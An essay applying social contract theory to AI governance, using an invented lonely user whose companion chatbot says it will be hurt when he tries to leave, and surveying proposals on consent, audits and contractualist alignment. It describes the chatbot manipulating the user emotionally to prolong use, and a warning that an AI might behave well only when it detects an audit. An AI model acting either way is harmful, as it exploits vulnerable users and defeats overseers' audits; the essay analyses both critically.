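# Social contract frameworks for AI governance, and protection against manipulation and emotional over-engagement

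## What a social contract is, and who the parties are when AI is governed

A social contract is an agreement, actual or imagined, that justifies the rules under which some people hold power over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* traces the idea to ancient Greece. Thomas Hobbes gave it its modern form in the seventeenth century, and John Locke, Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant reworked it. Political philosophers then mostly set it aside until John Rawls revived it in the twentieth century. The idea is usually applied to the state, but a social contract framework for AI governance applies it to the companies that build AI systems. Under such a framework, the rules for how these companies use their power are justified if the people affected by the systems agree to them, or would agree to them on fair terms.

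Dennis, an invented user, is 54, divorced, and new to his town. For seven months he has spent most evenings with a companion chatbot, which is designed to provide an ongoing personal relationship. He pays a monthly fee, and on the first day he ticked a box to accept terms of service he had not read. One night he types that he is going to bed and may give the app a rest for a while. The chatbot replies that it will be hurt if he leaves. He stays another forty minutes and keeps his subscription.

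Dennis agreed to terms when he ticked the box, but suppose they dealt with payment, data and age limits and didn't cover how the software may respond to a customer who wants to stop. The company chose how to train the system, though it may never have intended the particular sentence the software used. Dennis's sister, whom he used to ring in the evenings, agreed to nothing. Still, the company's decisions now affect how Dennis spends his nights. That is a form of power, and although it is slight in his case alone, it is considerable if the company has five million customers like him.

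### A test of justified power

Rousseau begins *The Social Contract* (1762) by observing that people are born free but live everywhere in chains, and asks what could make their condition legitimate. He argues that force cannot, because "to yield to force is an act of necessity, not of will", and he sees no way for necessity to create a duty. Legitimacy is the rightful holding of power, and even a very effective power can lack it. A company may be able to do something to its users, and they may put up with it, but neither fact settles whether it has the right to do it.

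In the general form of contract theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the theorist decides which rules are right by imagining choosers in a specified situation and working out which rules they would agree on. Their choice gives real people a reason to accept those rules, so far as real people can share the choosers' reasons. In the goodbye case, the real people are Dennis, his sister and the company's staff and owners, and the rule would let a chatbot express hurt when a user tries to leave. The agreement justifies a rule, rather than some independent truth about the good life, so a contract theorist does not first have to prove that friendship with software is bad for anybody.

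The main theories differ over who chooses, and in what situation. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that the reason to agree is security. People with no common power over them cannot rely on each other's promises, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Each person therefore agrees with all the others to obey a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace. The sovereign promises them nothing in return, so Hobbes concludes that the sovereign can never break the contract.

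Locke, writing in 1689, allowed rulers much less power. He argued that they hold it in trust for the public good and must govern by settled, published laws, and that the people may take it back if rulers betray that trust. He also argued that people cannot give a ruler absolute power, because they do not have such power over themselves.

Rousseau wanted people to make the laws they live under. He wrote that obedience to a law we prescribe to ourselves is liberty, while the mere impulse of appetite is slavery.

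Rawls turned the agreement into a thought experiment, the "original position", in which people choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance that hides their own place in society. Because they do not know the facts that set people at odds, they all find the same arguments convincing, and nobody can design the rules to favor themselves.

T. M. Scanlon's theory, called contractualism, does not use Rawls's veil of ignorance. It holds that an act is wrong if it conflicts with principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism* (Cohen, 2015) compares the two approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents contractualism as an interpretation of Kant's demand that we treat persons as ends and never merely as means.

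Rawls and Scanlon help most directly with the goodbye message itself. Rawls's test is whether a person who might turn out to be Dennis would permit it, and Scanlon's is whether Dennis's complaint against it outweighs the company's complaint against a ban. (Critics object that Scanlon's word "reasonably" assumes the verdict: we call the rejection reasonable because we already think the act wrong. The objection has some force, and the best protection against it is to spell out each side's complaint before judging.) The older three help more with the questions of who would make the company keep the rule, how people could withdraw the company's power if it did not, and whether users helped write the rule.

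### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Express consent is agreement that a person knowingly states. For example, a phone's owner taps "allow" when asked to share its location with a weather app. Hobbes set a fairly demanding standard, defining express signs of a contract as "words spoken with understanding of what they signify". By that standard, Dennis's ticked box is poor evidence of consent, because he knew he was accepting terms but had no idea what they were.

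Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. A music service emails its customers about new terms, for example, and treats those who keep listening as having accepted them. Locke applied the idea broadly, holding that even a man who merely travels on the highway tacitly consents to the government of the territory. But he also held that the obligation lasts only as long as the person enjoys the use of something there, and that someone who has given only tacit consent is free to give up what he holds and go elsewhere. Staying is therefore evidence of agreement only to the extent that the person has exit, meaning the practical ability to leave without losing too much. In Dennis's case, the reply arrives just as he is leaving and makes leaving harder. If the company later cites his continued use as a sign that he is content, it is citing something its own product helped to cause.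 This is true whether or not the reply is manipulation, which one disputed definition describes as influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under specified fair conditions, whether or not they have given it. For example, when a browser company repairs a security hole overnight on millions of computers, it asks hardly anyone first, but nearly everyone would say yes if it explained the hole and asked.

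Most contract theory since Rawls relies on hypothetical consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the famous objection in 1975 that an agreement I never made cannot bind me. Even if a calmer and better informed Dennis would have accepted the company's terms, the real Dennis did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Dworkin's point is decisive only where the imagined agreement is supposed to create an obligation, as a signature does. Contemporary theorists mostly use hypothetical consent to test what reasons people have. The browser company may install its repair because users have good reason to want it, and imagining whether they would agree is a way to check that they do. It seems to follow that hypothetical consent can support a rule about what companies may do, but could not make Dennis owe a cancellation fee.

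The test works only if the imagined choosers resemble the people who will live under the rule. In the encyclopedia's example, perfectly rational and informed choosers might have no religious beliefs. They would then see little point in religious freedom, so their choice would not help a society full of believers. Likewise, choosers who are never lonely would see no need for a rule about goodbyes. Anyone who runs the test for companion chatbots has to imagine choosers who know that some users will be in Dennis's position, and that any of the choosers might be one of them.

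### Bargaining for advantage, and justification to equals

Contract theorists divide roughly into those who treat agreement as bargaining and those who treat it as giving each other reasons. Followers of Hobbes, such as David Gauthier, picture self-interested parties who accept rules because each does better with them than without. Rawls and Scanlon picture people who owe one another a justification as free and equal persons. The two approaches may well lead to similar rules when the parties are about equally strong, but they can lead to different ones when one party is much stronger.

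An example with invented numbers shows how. The company and Dennis must settle on one of two rules. Under the plain rule, the chatbot answers a goodbye with a simple good night, and each side gets 5. Under the clinging rule, the chatbot may express hurt at a goodbye. Dennis then uses the app more, and the company gets 7 and Dennis 2. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, the one theorists favour most, selects the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what each would have with no deal.

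| | Plain rule | Clinging rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (company, Dennis) | 5, 5 | 7, 2 |
| Product if neither has a fallback | 5 × 5 = 25 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| Product if the company's fallback is worth 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

If neither side has a fallback, they settle on the plain rule. If the company has a fallback worth 4, because it has plenty of other customers, and Dennis has only an empty evening worth 0, they settle on the clinging rule, even though it produces less in total. The outcome changes because the company is better able to walk away, while each rule's effect on Dennis stays the same.

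Rawls rejected bargaining solutions for this reason, remarking that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness". On these numbers, a chooser behind the veil, who might be Dennis or a shareholder, would pick the plain rule whether she guards against the worst outcome or maximizes the average. Scanlon's test probably gives the same answer, though a lot depends on how the principle is worded, since users who want warmth could reasonably object to a ban on any warmth at parting. The company's situation also matters. If the plain rule would put it out of business, users would lose the service too, and everyone would have to weigh that. But the company may not present its indifference to losing Dennis as a reason for him to accept worse terms.

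Hobbes accepted that an agreement can favour the stronger party and still bind the weaker one. He held that a weaker prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it, and that a man who has promised a ransom must pay it. But Hobbes began from rough equality, in which "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", and he thought that people who believe themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. A single customer has no comparable power over a developer. Consumer software mostly comes at a posted price and on fixed terms, which Dennis could only accept or refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this kind of arrangement as a bargain, though an extremely asymmetric one.

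The bargaining view still has some merit, because rules that appeal only to self-interest should hold up even among knaves, and David Hume advised designing institutions as if everyone were one. The usual answer is that people who can trust each other would find such rules clumsy and wasteful. Justification to equals is the better guide to what the rules for a companion chatbot should be, but the bargaining view's assumption of self-interest is more useful for judging whether a company would keep those rules once they cost it money.

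### The parties and their relations

AI governance involves four parties. The user is the person who interacts with the system. The developer is whoever controls how the service is trained, behaves and changes; if several firms share that control, each is a developer. The wider public includes people who never use the product, such as Dennis's sister. The state makes and enforces law for all of them. Some users are children, who, according to both Hobbes and Locke, cannot bind themselves and need a parent or guardian to act for them.

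The classical authors wrote about the relation between citizens and their state. The state can fine and imprison its citizens, and few of them can easily leave, but in a democracy citizens can vote a government out.

The public usually has no agreement of any kind with a developer. Dennis's sister, for example, never took out a subscription, so she has none to cancel. If her brother now talks to the chatbot on the evenings when he used to ring her, she can complain to the company or turn to the law. Any claim that she has accepted the arrangement would have to rest on hypothetical consent.

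A user and a developer have a contract in the ordinary legal sense, with a price and written terms. The developer drafted all of it, and the user can leave, at least in principle.

A document titled "social contract for AI" might concern any of these relations, and it matters which, because agreement in one does not carry over to another. A company that cites its millions of sign-ups as proof of public acceptance is treating its users' consent as everybody's. A government that allows a product onto the market has not agreed, on Dennis's behalf, that the product may press him to stay. A developer can rewrite its own terms, but it is not a Hobbesian sovereign, because the state has power over it. The state therefore has two roles. It is answerable to its citizens under their own contract, and it provides the enforcement that Hobbes thought every other covenant needed. Without that enforcement,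 a developer would decide for itself whether its chatbot had treated Dennis fairly, and one of Locke's chief reasons for wanting a government was to stop people from judging their own cases.

The chatbot is not a fifth party. Hobbes's account of representation is more useful here than his argument that covenants with animals are impossible because animals do not understand speech and cannot accept a transfer of rights. That argument does not apply neatly to software that produces fluent acceptances on request. On his account of representation, someone can speak for an inanimate thing, such as a church, a hospital or a bridge, but the thing itself cannot be the "author" of an undertaking, the one who owns the words and answers for them. When an agent makes a covenant with an author's authority, the covenant binds the author. By analogy, the words on Dennis's screen belong to the company.

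The analogy has a weakness, because Hobbes's agent binds the author only within the limits of the commission, and anyone who deals with an agent without knowing those limits does so at his own risk. A developer could say that it never commissioned the goodbye message, and leave Dennis with the consequences. Control is a better basis for responsibility than authorisation. The company trains the system, can test what it produces when a user says goodnight, and can change it next week, and Dennis can do none of this. Whether some AI system might one day have interests that a contract ought to protect is a separate dispute, and the company would be responsible for this message either way. The message is persuasive partly because it presents the chatbot as someone to whom Dennis owes something, but whatever agreement he has is with the developer.

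## Proposals for a social contract for AI

Several writers have proposed a social contract for AI since 2017, but they mean different things by it. Some mean an agreement among everyone a system affects. Others mean a general willingness to accept a technology, or a company's standing with the people around it. It helps to compare the proposals by who agrees with whom, what they agree about, and how anyone would notice a breach. This section covers proposals about who may set the rules for AI, not calls for a "new social contract" about jobs and income, which concern what a country owes to people whose work machines take over.

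### Society in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who supervises an automated system and can step in, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives this person two roles. One is to catch mistakes. If a credit-scoring program rejects an adult because somebody mistyped her age, a clerk who sees her photograph can correct the error. The other is to be held accountable when the system does harm, because nobody knows how to punish an algorithm.

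Rahwan, a computer scientist then at MIT, thinks human supervision of AI works where everybody wants the same thing, as when everyone on a plane wants it to land safely. But people disagree about what a news feed should show to millions of voters, or how driverless cars should divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, and an expert supervisor has no special authority to settle such questions. Rahwan proposes adding a social contract to the human supervision. Society would have to agree on trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, and on how to distribute the benefits and burdens. He compares this to setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would end road deaths, but it would also end driving, so regulators look for a figure the public is comfortable with and adjust it as they learn.

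The parties to Rahwan's contract are human stakeholders, and the machines only mediate between them. Governments and industry bodies would write the terms into regulations and standards. (In his closing pages he writes instead of a contract "between humans and governance algorithms". The earlier version is the one worth keeping, since an algorithm can no more be a party than Dennis's chatbot can.)

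His most practical proposals are about detecting breaches of the contract. He argues that reading a system's source code reveals little, because the behaviour comes from the code and the data together. Auditors should instead test what the system does, for example by sending a job-matching program applications that differ only in some irrelevant respect. He also warns that an AI system might behave well only when it detects an audit, much as some cars had "defeat devices" that interfered with their emissions controls on the road while they still passed the official test. Monitoring therefore has to continue after release, in real conditions, probably with other programs doing some of it.

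An auditor could apply this to a companion chatbot by opening a thousand accounts, typing "good night" on each, and counting the replies that press the user to stay. The auditor would also need records from real accounts, because Dennis, after seven months of conversation, may get replies that a day-old test account never gets.

Rahwan says less about how society would reach its agreement. He points to his team's online survey about driverless-car dilemmas, which had collected more than 30 million decisions, and to the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal to program cars to follow the choice people would make behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. But the survey's respondents gave opinions and did not agree to be bound by the result. Rahwan accepts the journalist Walter Lippmann's point that the public cannot master every technical question, but argues that experts alone cannot dictate a society's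 values. That seems right, but it leaves open who has the authority to declare that an agreement exists.

### Adoption and the social licence

Snyder Caron and Gupta (2020), in *The Social Contract for AI*, define the contract more loosely. It arises, in their account, when there is "sufficient consensus within society to adopt and implement this new technology". One party is society, and the other is whoever builds and deploys the system. They list four conditions for such a consensus:

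- **An accepted purpose.** The developer states in plain language, before release, what the system is for, and the purpose respects human rights.
- **A safe and responsible method.** Technical standards, certification and a means of interrupting the system all help here.
- **An understood level of risk.** No technology is free of risk, so the public has to know roughly what it is accepting.
- **A beneficial outcome.** Public consultation settles who is supposed to benefit, and what counts as a benefit.

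They expect regulators to look for breaches, and courts, ombudsmen or insurance schemes to compensate people. They also want developers to monitor systems that keep learning after release, because these systems can drift from the purpose people accepted. Suppose a company launches a companion chatbot to ease loneliness, and the chatbot gradually learns to prolong conversations. On their account, the company should detect the change and act on it.

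The problem is treating adoption as agreement. People adopt a product because they find it useful or entertaining, which is some evidence that they like it but much weaker evidence that they accept the rules its maker follows. Snyder Caron and Gupta see part of this problem and object to adoption in "stealth mode", where companies or governments introduce a system with poor disclosure. But even a product people adopt openly can contain a feature they don't know about, as Dennis's did.

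Business writers prefer to speak of a "social licence", meaning the informal public approval a company needs on top of its legal permits. Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022), in *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust*, argue that a company must earn this licence before it deploys AI, must go on earning it afterwards, and cannot award it to itself. The parties are the company and its stakeholders, including customers, employees, investors and citizens. The terms rest on what they call three pillars: fairness and transparency, benefits that outweigh the costs, and trust. Their main example is the contact-tracing app of 2020. Apple and Google designed the underlying technology with privacy in mind and it worked as they intended, yet the apps failed in the United States because people did not trust companies and governments with data about their health and movements.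 (All three writers are consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which advises some of the companies they mention.)

The standard history traces the expression "social licence to operate" to mining companies that met local opposition. *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (2026) casts doubt on this history and finds much the same idea in a Royal Society of Arts inquiry of 1993–1995 and in the North American chemical industry. In both accounts, the idea developed in discussions about business rather than in political philosophy, and it still serves a business purpose. *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence* (Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes, 2026) describes public legitimacy as a competitive advantage and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who says the industry must earn "the social permission to consume energy".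 By June 2026, Nadella was applying the phrase to jobs as well (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*).

A company discovers that it has lost its social licence when people obstruct its work. According to Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes, opponents blocked or delayed US data centre projects worth about $98 billion in 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a 'Social License'* describes Clearview AI, a startup that built a face-recognition database from online photographs it had collected without permission. Many people called for a ban, and Twitter, YouTube and Facebook sent the company legal demands. Clearview later offered its technology for contact tracing, but this did not win back acceptance.

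In both cases outsiders could see what the company was doing and had some means of obstructing it. Neighbours notice a data centre, and a local authority can refuse the permit. A companion chatbot needs no planning permission, and people use it in private and mostly like it. Public anger may come eventually, but it is a slow and unreliable warning of problems with this kind of product. A legal permit also comes with a procedure for revoking it, whereas *The Social Licence to Operate* leaves open what governments should do when the public has clearly withdrawn its acceptance.

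*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), offers a partial remedy. It recommends community benefit agreements, which are enforceable contracts between a company and the people who live near its site. These replace vague approval with specific legal terms. IHRB concedes that their success depends on the community's bargaining power. Chatbot users are scattered and do not know each other, so they can hardly bargain at all.

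On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the agreement recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Unlike the agreement in most social contract theories, this one is real and express, but the companies judge their own breaches, and it lacks the enforcing power that Hobbes thought covenants need.

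### Five theories and a hybrid

*AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to apply the social contract tradition to AI. It compares Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Rawls with Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the only justified state is a minimal one that protects people from force and enforces their agreements.

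They examine each theorist for three forms of legitimacy. An authority has procedural legitimacy if it follows established rules, moral-substantive legitimacy if it meets standards such as fairness or respect for rights, and recognitional legitimacy if the people under it accept that it is entitled to govern them. An authority can have one form and lack another. A benefits agency might follow its own rules while its software underpays disabled claimants, or it might pay everyone correctly while claimants still see it as imposed on them by outsiders.

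Chung and Schiff then compare each theorist's view of explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent in a grid of thirty cells, which shows large disagreements. Hobbes requires one founding covenant, after which continued obedience counts as acceptance. Rousseau gives tacit consent no weight, because a citizen who merely fails to object has taken no part in making the law. Rawls relies on hypothetical consent, and Nozick rejects it for much the same reason as Dworkin.

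Each of the theories is difficult to apply to AI in government. Chung and Schiff combine a principle from each in a hybrid model.

| Theorist | Where AI in government strains the theory | What the hybrid takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Lower crime figures alone could justify a police risk-scoring tool, even one that targets some communities unfairly | A named authority that is legally accountable for each system |
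| Locke | People cannot avoid automated tax filing or digital identity checks, so they have no real exit | A way to reverse decisions that affect people's rights |
| Rousseau | Officials put rules into software that citizens neither write nor see | Participation, through citizens' assemblies and design workshops |
| Rawls | Most of those affected lack the information that shared reasoning requires | Fairness tests for unequal impact, with correction where a system fails |
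| Nozick | Data brokers can profile people without any transaction for the theory to assess | Practical alternatives to dealing with the system |

The five theorists were thinking of territorial states, and none of them anticipated multinational companies that verify identities and score credit across borders. Chung and Schiff derive three dilemmas from this gap. First, AI can spread harm thinly over many people, while liability law is built around individual victims. Second, opaque systems obscure who is responsible. Third, AI systems operate globally, while a government's authority ends at its border. Chung and Schiff answer each dilemma with a combination of principles. For the third, they would pair local participation with national accountability and add transnational ethics councils.

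Under the hybrid model, independent audits, citizen juries, public dashboards and regular surveys of the people affected would reveal breaches. Audits of predictive policing would be quarterly. Where nobody can opt out, Chung and Schiff want safeguards that come as close as possible to the conditions for consent. For instance, a tax authority could publish new algorithmic rules and give citizens time to challenge them before they take effect.

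Chung and Schiff compare theories and illustrate them with examples, but they do not test whether any institution of this kind works. Their hybrid takes one principle from each of five theories that contradict one another, and combining the principles does not remove the contradictions. A citizens' assembly might vote for a rule that then fails the fairness test. Nozick would object to the fairness test itself if officials used it to redistribute benefits. Chung and Schiff give no order of priority for such cases, which a working contract would need. Their list is still useful as a checklist, since an arrangement that fails all five principles can hardly be legitimate.

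### From a public agency to a consumer chatbot

Nearly all of Chung and Schiff's examples come from public administration, such as welfare, policing and tax. A product like Dennis's differs in several ways, some of which favour the company. A person who needs welfare has to deal with the agency's software, but Dennis didn't have to subscribe, so consent is possible in his case even though it seems unachievable in the tax office.

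On the other hand, the agency has authority that the company lacks, because it acts under a statute that elected legislators passed and can repeal. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that private AI companies already set rules with public effects and that good internal procedures cannot make up for the lack of such authorisation. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Such a board may make those decisions fairer and better reasoned, but it does not justify Meta's power to make them. Abiri would place important rules in institutions that the public already accepts as authoritative, require reasons that ordinary people can follow, and guarantee independent review.

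Abiri writes about perceived legitimacy, or whether people believe that power is rightful. His argument about authorisation seems to apply to rightful power as well, but it is stronger for systems that more people use. A search engine that most of a country uses is plausibly a kind of government, while a companion app with ten thousand subscribers is more like a shop, and ordinary consumer law may be enough for most of what it does.

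The principles of the hybrid model also need adapting to chatbots. Naming who is accountable is simple when one company trains and sells the chatbot, but harder when an app maker rents the underlying model from a larger firm. An agency that wrongly stops a benefit can restore it with back pay, but nobody can give Dennis back seven months of evenings, so preventing harm matters more than reversing it. An agency consults citizens, whereas a company tends to consult its current customers, who include its heaviest users but not the people who quit. Fairness between groups becomes a question of who is harmed. If a chatbot's clinging goodbyes don't harm most users but do considerable harm to the loneliest, an average satisfaction score will hide it. Rival apps give Dennis a practical alternative only if they behave differently.

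The largest change is in how people notice a breach. A claimant who loses a benefit knows it at once and has every reason to complain. Dennis enjoys what he is getting and may never think of the message as a wrong, so complaints to the company will understate the problem. The surveys that Chung and Schiff recommend will understate it even more, because the product under review talks to the respondents every night. For this kind of product, Rahwan's outside audits of behaviour are better than any measure of how content people feel.

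### Whether staying amounts to agreeing

Some writers hold that users already have an unwritten contract with technology companies. In *We Must Re-Negotiate the Algorithmic Contract*, Marichal (2025) argues that people get familiarity, efficiency and a sense of security, and in return give up exploring what they might otherwise have come across. He applies this to AI friends, prompted by Mark Zuckerberg's remark that the average American has fewer than three friends but wants fifteen. Marichal thinks the bargain is a bad one and wants to renegotiate it. But he infers that the bargain exists from the way people behave, a kind of inference that has been criticized since the eighteenth century.

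David Hume's essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) attacked the claim that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation a government could have, but denied that it was common. He argued that a person can consent tacitly only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice", and that most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. Most of them also could not leave if they wanted to. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to go abroad. Hume compared this to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he jumped off.

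The man on the ship complains that he never chose to board and that he cannot get off. Dennis can make the first complaint only in part, because he chose to subscribe and ticked the box himself. But terms of service commonly let the company change them, and the company can also retrain the chatbot without changing the terms. If it does either in the fourth month, Dennis will be in an arrangement he did not choose.

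The second complaint is a matter of degree. Leaving wouldn't kill Dennis, but he would lose the only record of seven months of conversation, which is on the company's servers, and his evenings would be empty again. Citizens who use a public service are stuck from the start, and Chung and Schiff say that Locke's right of exit collapses there. Dennis could have left easily on the first day, but leaving has become harder every month, so the longer he stays, the weaker the evidence that he consents.

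In a hypothetical group of 100 subscribers, 60 are content and 40 would rather stop. When leaving is easy, 57 of the contented subscribers renew, along with 4 of the others who never get round to cancelling. Of these 61 subscribers, 93 per cent are content, so the company can reasonably treat renewal as a sign of approval. If leaving is painful, 36 of the 40 discontented subscribers renew instead of 4. The company then keeps 93 subscribers, but only 61 per cent of them are content, compared with 60 per cent of the original group. Retention has risen by about half, but renewal is no longer useful evidence that subscribers approve.

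Hume himself supplies the best reply to his objection. He wrote that the truest tacit consent is that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Someone who takes up an optional service is often in that position. Nobody is born into using a companion app, and most people live well without one. If any difficulty in leaving invalidated consent, nobody could consent to a gym membership or a lease. Treating adults as incapable of choosing a chatbot would also be disrespectful.

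This reply succeeds for services that are really optional, provided the customer's position resembles the settler's. The customer must know the rules beforehand, be able to leave easily, and get a fresh choice when the rules change significantly. A worker whose employer has adopted an AI assistant, or a pupil whose school has, is closer to the peasant. Dennis was at first a settler with respect to the price, but never with respect to the goodbye message, because no rule he could have read beforehand covered it. Hume also remarked that rulers depend much less on a settler's allegiance than on a native's. A company that relies on free consent should likewise expect many customers to leave.

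*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) proposes a digital social contract that starts from human dignity and sets limits people cannot waive. This avoids disputes over whether a particular user consented, but someone still has to decide what the limits are.

### The people the contract leaves out

Hume noticed another weakness. He estimated that even in Athens, the most extensive democracy he knew of, less than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had ever voted for them, counting women, slaves and foreigners.

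Two modern critics argue that such exclusions shaped the social contract from the beginning. In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), the political theorist Carole Pateman argues that the story of free individuals founding a state conceals an earlier bargain that gave men power over women. Most classical contract theorists denied women the standing of free individuals, yet expected them to enter one contract, marriage, which placed them under a husband's authority. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), the philosopher Charles Mills argues that the agreement that actually shaped the modern world was among white people, who assigned everyone else a lower status and so permitted themselves to conquer and enslave them. On both accounts, the language of consent made this domination harder to see.

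A contract for AI could repeat this. IHRB's list of people whose interests are at stake, often without their knowledge or consent, includes workers in data supply chains and communities beside data centres. The list could also include people who never use the product, such as Dennis's sister, and children, for whom others must agree. Görgen observes that the governments of the Global South watched the White House agreement without taking part, though their citizens use the same systems. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, similarly complains that Americans have no say while a handful of executives and officials decide in private.

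Giving these people a seat only partly meets the objection, because Pateman's wives were parties to a contract whose terms subordinated them. A data worker has likewise signed an employment contract, and Dennis has accepted terms of service. IHRB reports that companies often consult communities facing new data centres to gather information, but share no power with them. The social licence is open to the same criticism. Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023) argue that racialised and colonial ways of thinking underlie its use in mining and other extractive industries.

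Contractarians reply that these criticisms discredit the historical contracts but not the test itself, which shows what was wrong with them. A chooser behind Rawls's veil might turn out to be a data worker, so she has no reason to accept rules that sacrifice data workers. Under Scanlon's version, anyone affected by a principle may object to it, even if they never opened an account. Mills similarly wanted to keep the imagined contract but give the choosers knowledge of racial history, so that they would choose rules to correct for it. Pateman thought the contract approach could not be fixed.

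The reply is good, but it has a practical limit. Somebody has to imagine the choosers and can include only the complaints he or she has heard of, so a theorist who has never met a data worker may leave out the objection that matters most to one. Imagined agreement can show that Dennis's sister has a claim, but she is more likely than a philosopher to know what it is. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) calls instead for representative institutions that speak for the people AI systems affect.

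## Finding the terms: imagined agreement and public assemblies

A large AI service may affect millions of people, who cannot all meet to negotiate its rules. Some of them, like Dennis's sister, have never dealt with the company. Whoever writes the rules has to work out what these people would agree to, or ask a sample of them. Researchers, developers and governments have tried both.

### Cheaper versions of an ideal agreement

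*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should estimate for themselves what the people affected by a decision would agree to. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and computing power.

Levine and colleagues' ideal is a negotiation among everyone the decision affects. The negotiators are rational, know all the relevant facts and have unlimited time. They may not deceive, manipulate or coerce each other, and each joins only if she expects to do better than without the agreement. To compare outcomes, the researchers suggest the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains, as in the earlier example of the plain and clinging rules.

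No system could calculate this for most real decisions, because it would need to know what each person wants, how strongly, and how each would fare without a deal. A system can save effort by simulating the negotiation, or by reusing the result of an old one, instead of bringing people together. It can also use a general rule instead of treating every case separately. Real negotiation over a single case comes closest to the ideal but takes the most effort, while following a stored rule takes the least.

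Several methods lie in between. In virtual bargaining, the system models each person's interests and simulates the negotiation. In universalisation, it works out what would happen if everyone followed the same policy and checks whether the result is acceptable. The system can also give each person's welfare a standard weight and pick the action with the highest weighted total, or look for the closest precedent among cases that people have already judged.

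The system then picks the method with the highest expected benefit after subtracting the effort it takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that following a stored rule takes 1 unit of effort and simulating a negotiation takes 6. On an ordinary night, the rule "let the user go" and the simulation both lead to a reply worth 25, so the rule scores 24 and the simulation 19. One night, Dennis says goodbye just after writing that he sees no reason to wake up tomorrow. Nearly everyone would want the chatbot to keep him talking long enough to direct him to help. The rule now leads to a reply worth only 4, so it scores 3, while the simulation still scores 19. The difficulty is that the system must recognise the unusual night before it has run the simulation.

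Levine and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 240 invented cases, half of them easy and half hard. In the hard cases, everyone would benefit if the AI broke a common rule. For example, an AI agent might need to open a colleague's protected file when it cannot reach the colleague to ask. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain got nearly everything right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method first were accurate on most cases and wrote less than those that always simulated a bargain. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal. The experiment therefore shows that models can reason in this style when told to, but it does not establish whether the colleague would really have agreed.

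The Nash product is also a poor standard for a dispute between a company and its customer because it favours the side that can more easily walk away, as the earlier example showed. Levine and colleagues accept that other standards, including Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection, could replace it, and a replacement seems necessary for companion chatbots.

### Reasonable rejection as a calculation

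*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) turns Scanlon's test into a procedure a computer can run. It uses formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasons as arguments, records which ones conflict, and computes which can be accepted given those conflicts.

An objection must meet three of Scanlon's conditions. It must be personal, meaning it concerns somebody's own interests. It must be individual, so nobody may add up the complaints of many people. It must also be generic, so anyone in the same position could raise it. Each person's reasons get a number for how strongly the action affects a value such as privacy. The program drops reasons below a threshold and builds the rest into arguments for or against the action. When two arguments conflict, the one with the higher number wins.

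In one example, a home assistant knows that a man has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is now talking to his partner. The man's interest in privacy scores 3. The partner's interest in making informed choices scores 2, which just meets the threshold. Because the privacy interest scores higher, the assistant keeps the secret. If the man had consented to disclosure, a further rule would cancel his privacy argument and the assistant could tell the partner.

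The program never adds complaints together, so ten partners with a score of 2 would still lose. On this view, a slight pleasure for each of a product's five million users cannot outweigh a serious harm to one of them, though it could for a company that looks at average satisfaction.

But the answer depends on the scores. If the partner's interest scored 4, the assistant would tell. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually set the scores or infer them from context, and they warn that people could exaggerate their own. They also admit having no principled account of how strong an argument must be before rejection counts as reasonable. Critics of Scanlon say that the word "reasonably" already assumes the verdict. The choice of scores can assume it too, although outsiders can at least inspect the scores.

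The framework also scores each action separately. A message that keeps Dennis up for forty minutes might score below the threshold, and the program would then ignore every such message, even though two hundred of those nights could do him a lot of harm.

### Choosing from behind a veil

In both proposals, a designer or a machine imagines the agreement. Experimenters have instead put real people in a situation somewhat like Rawls's original position, where they choose a rule before they know how it will affect them.

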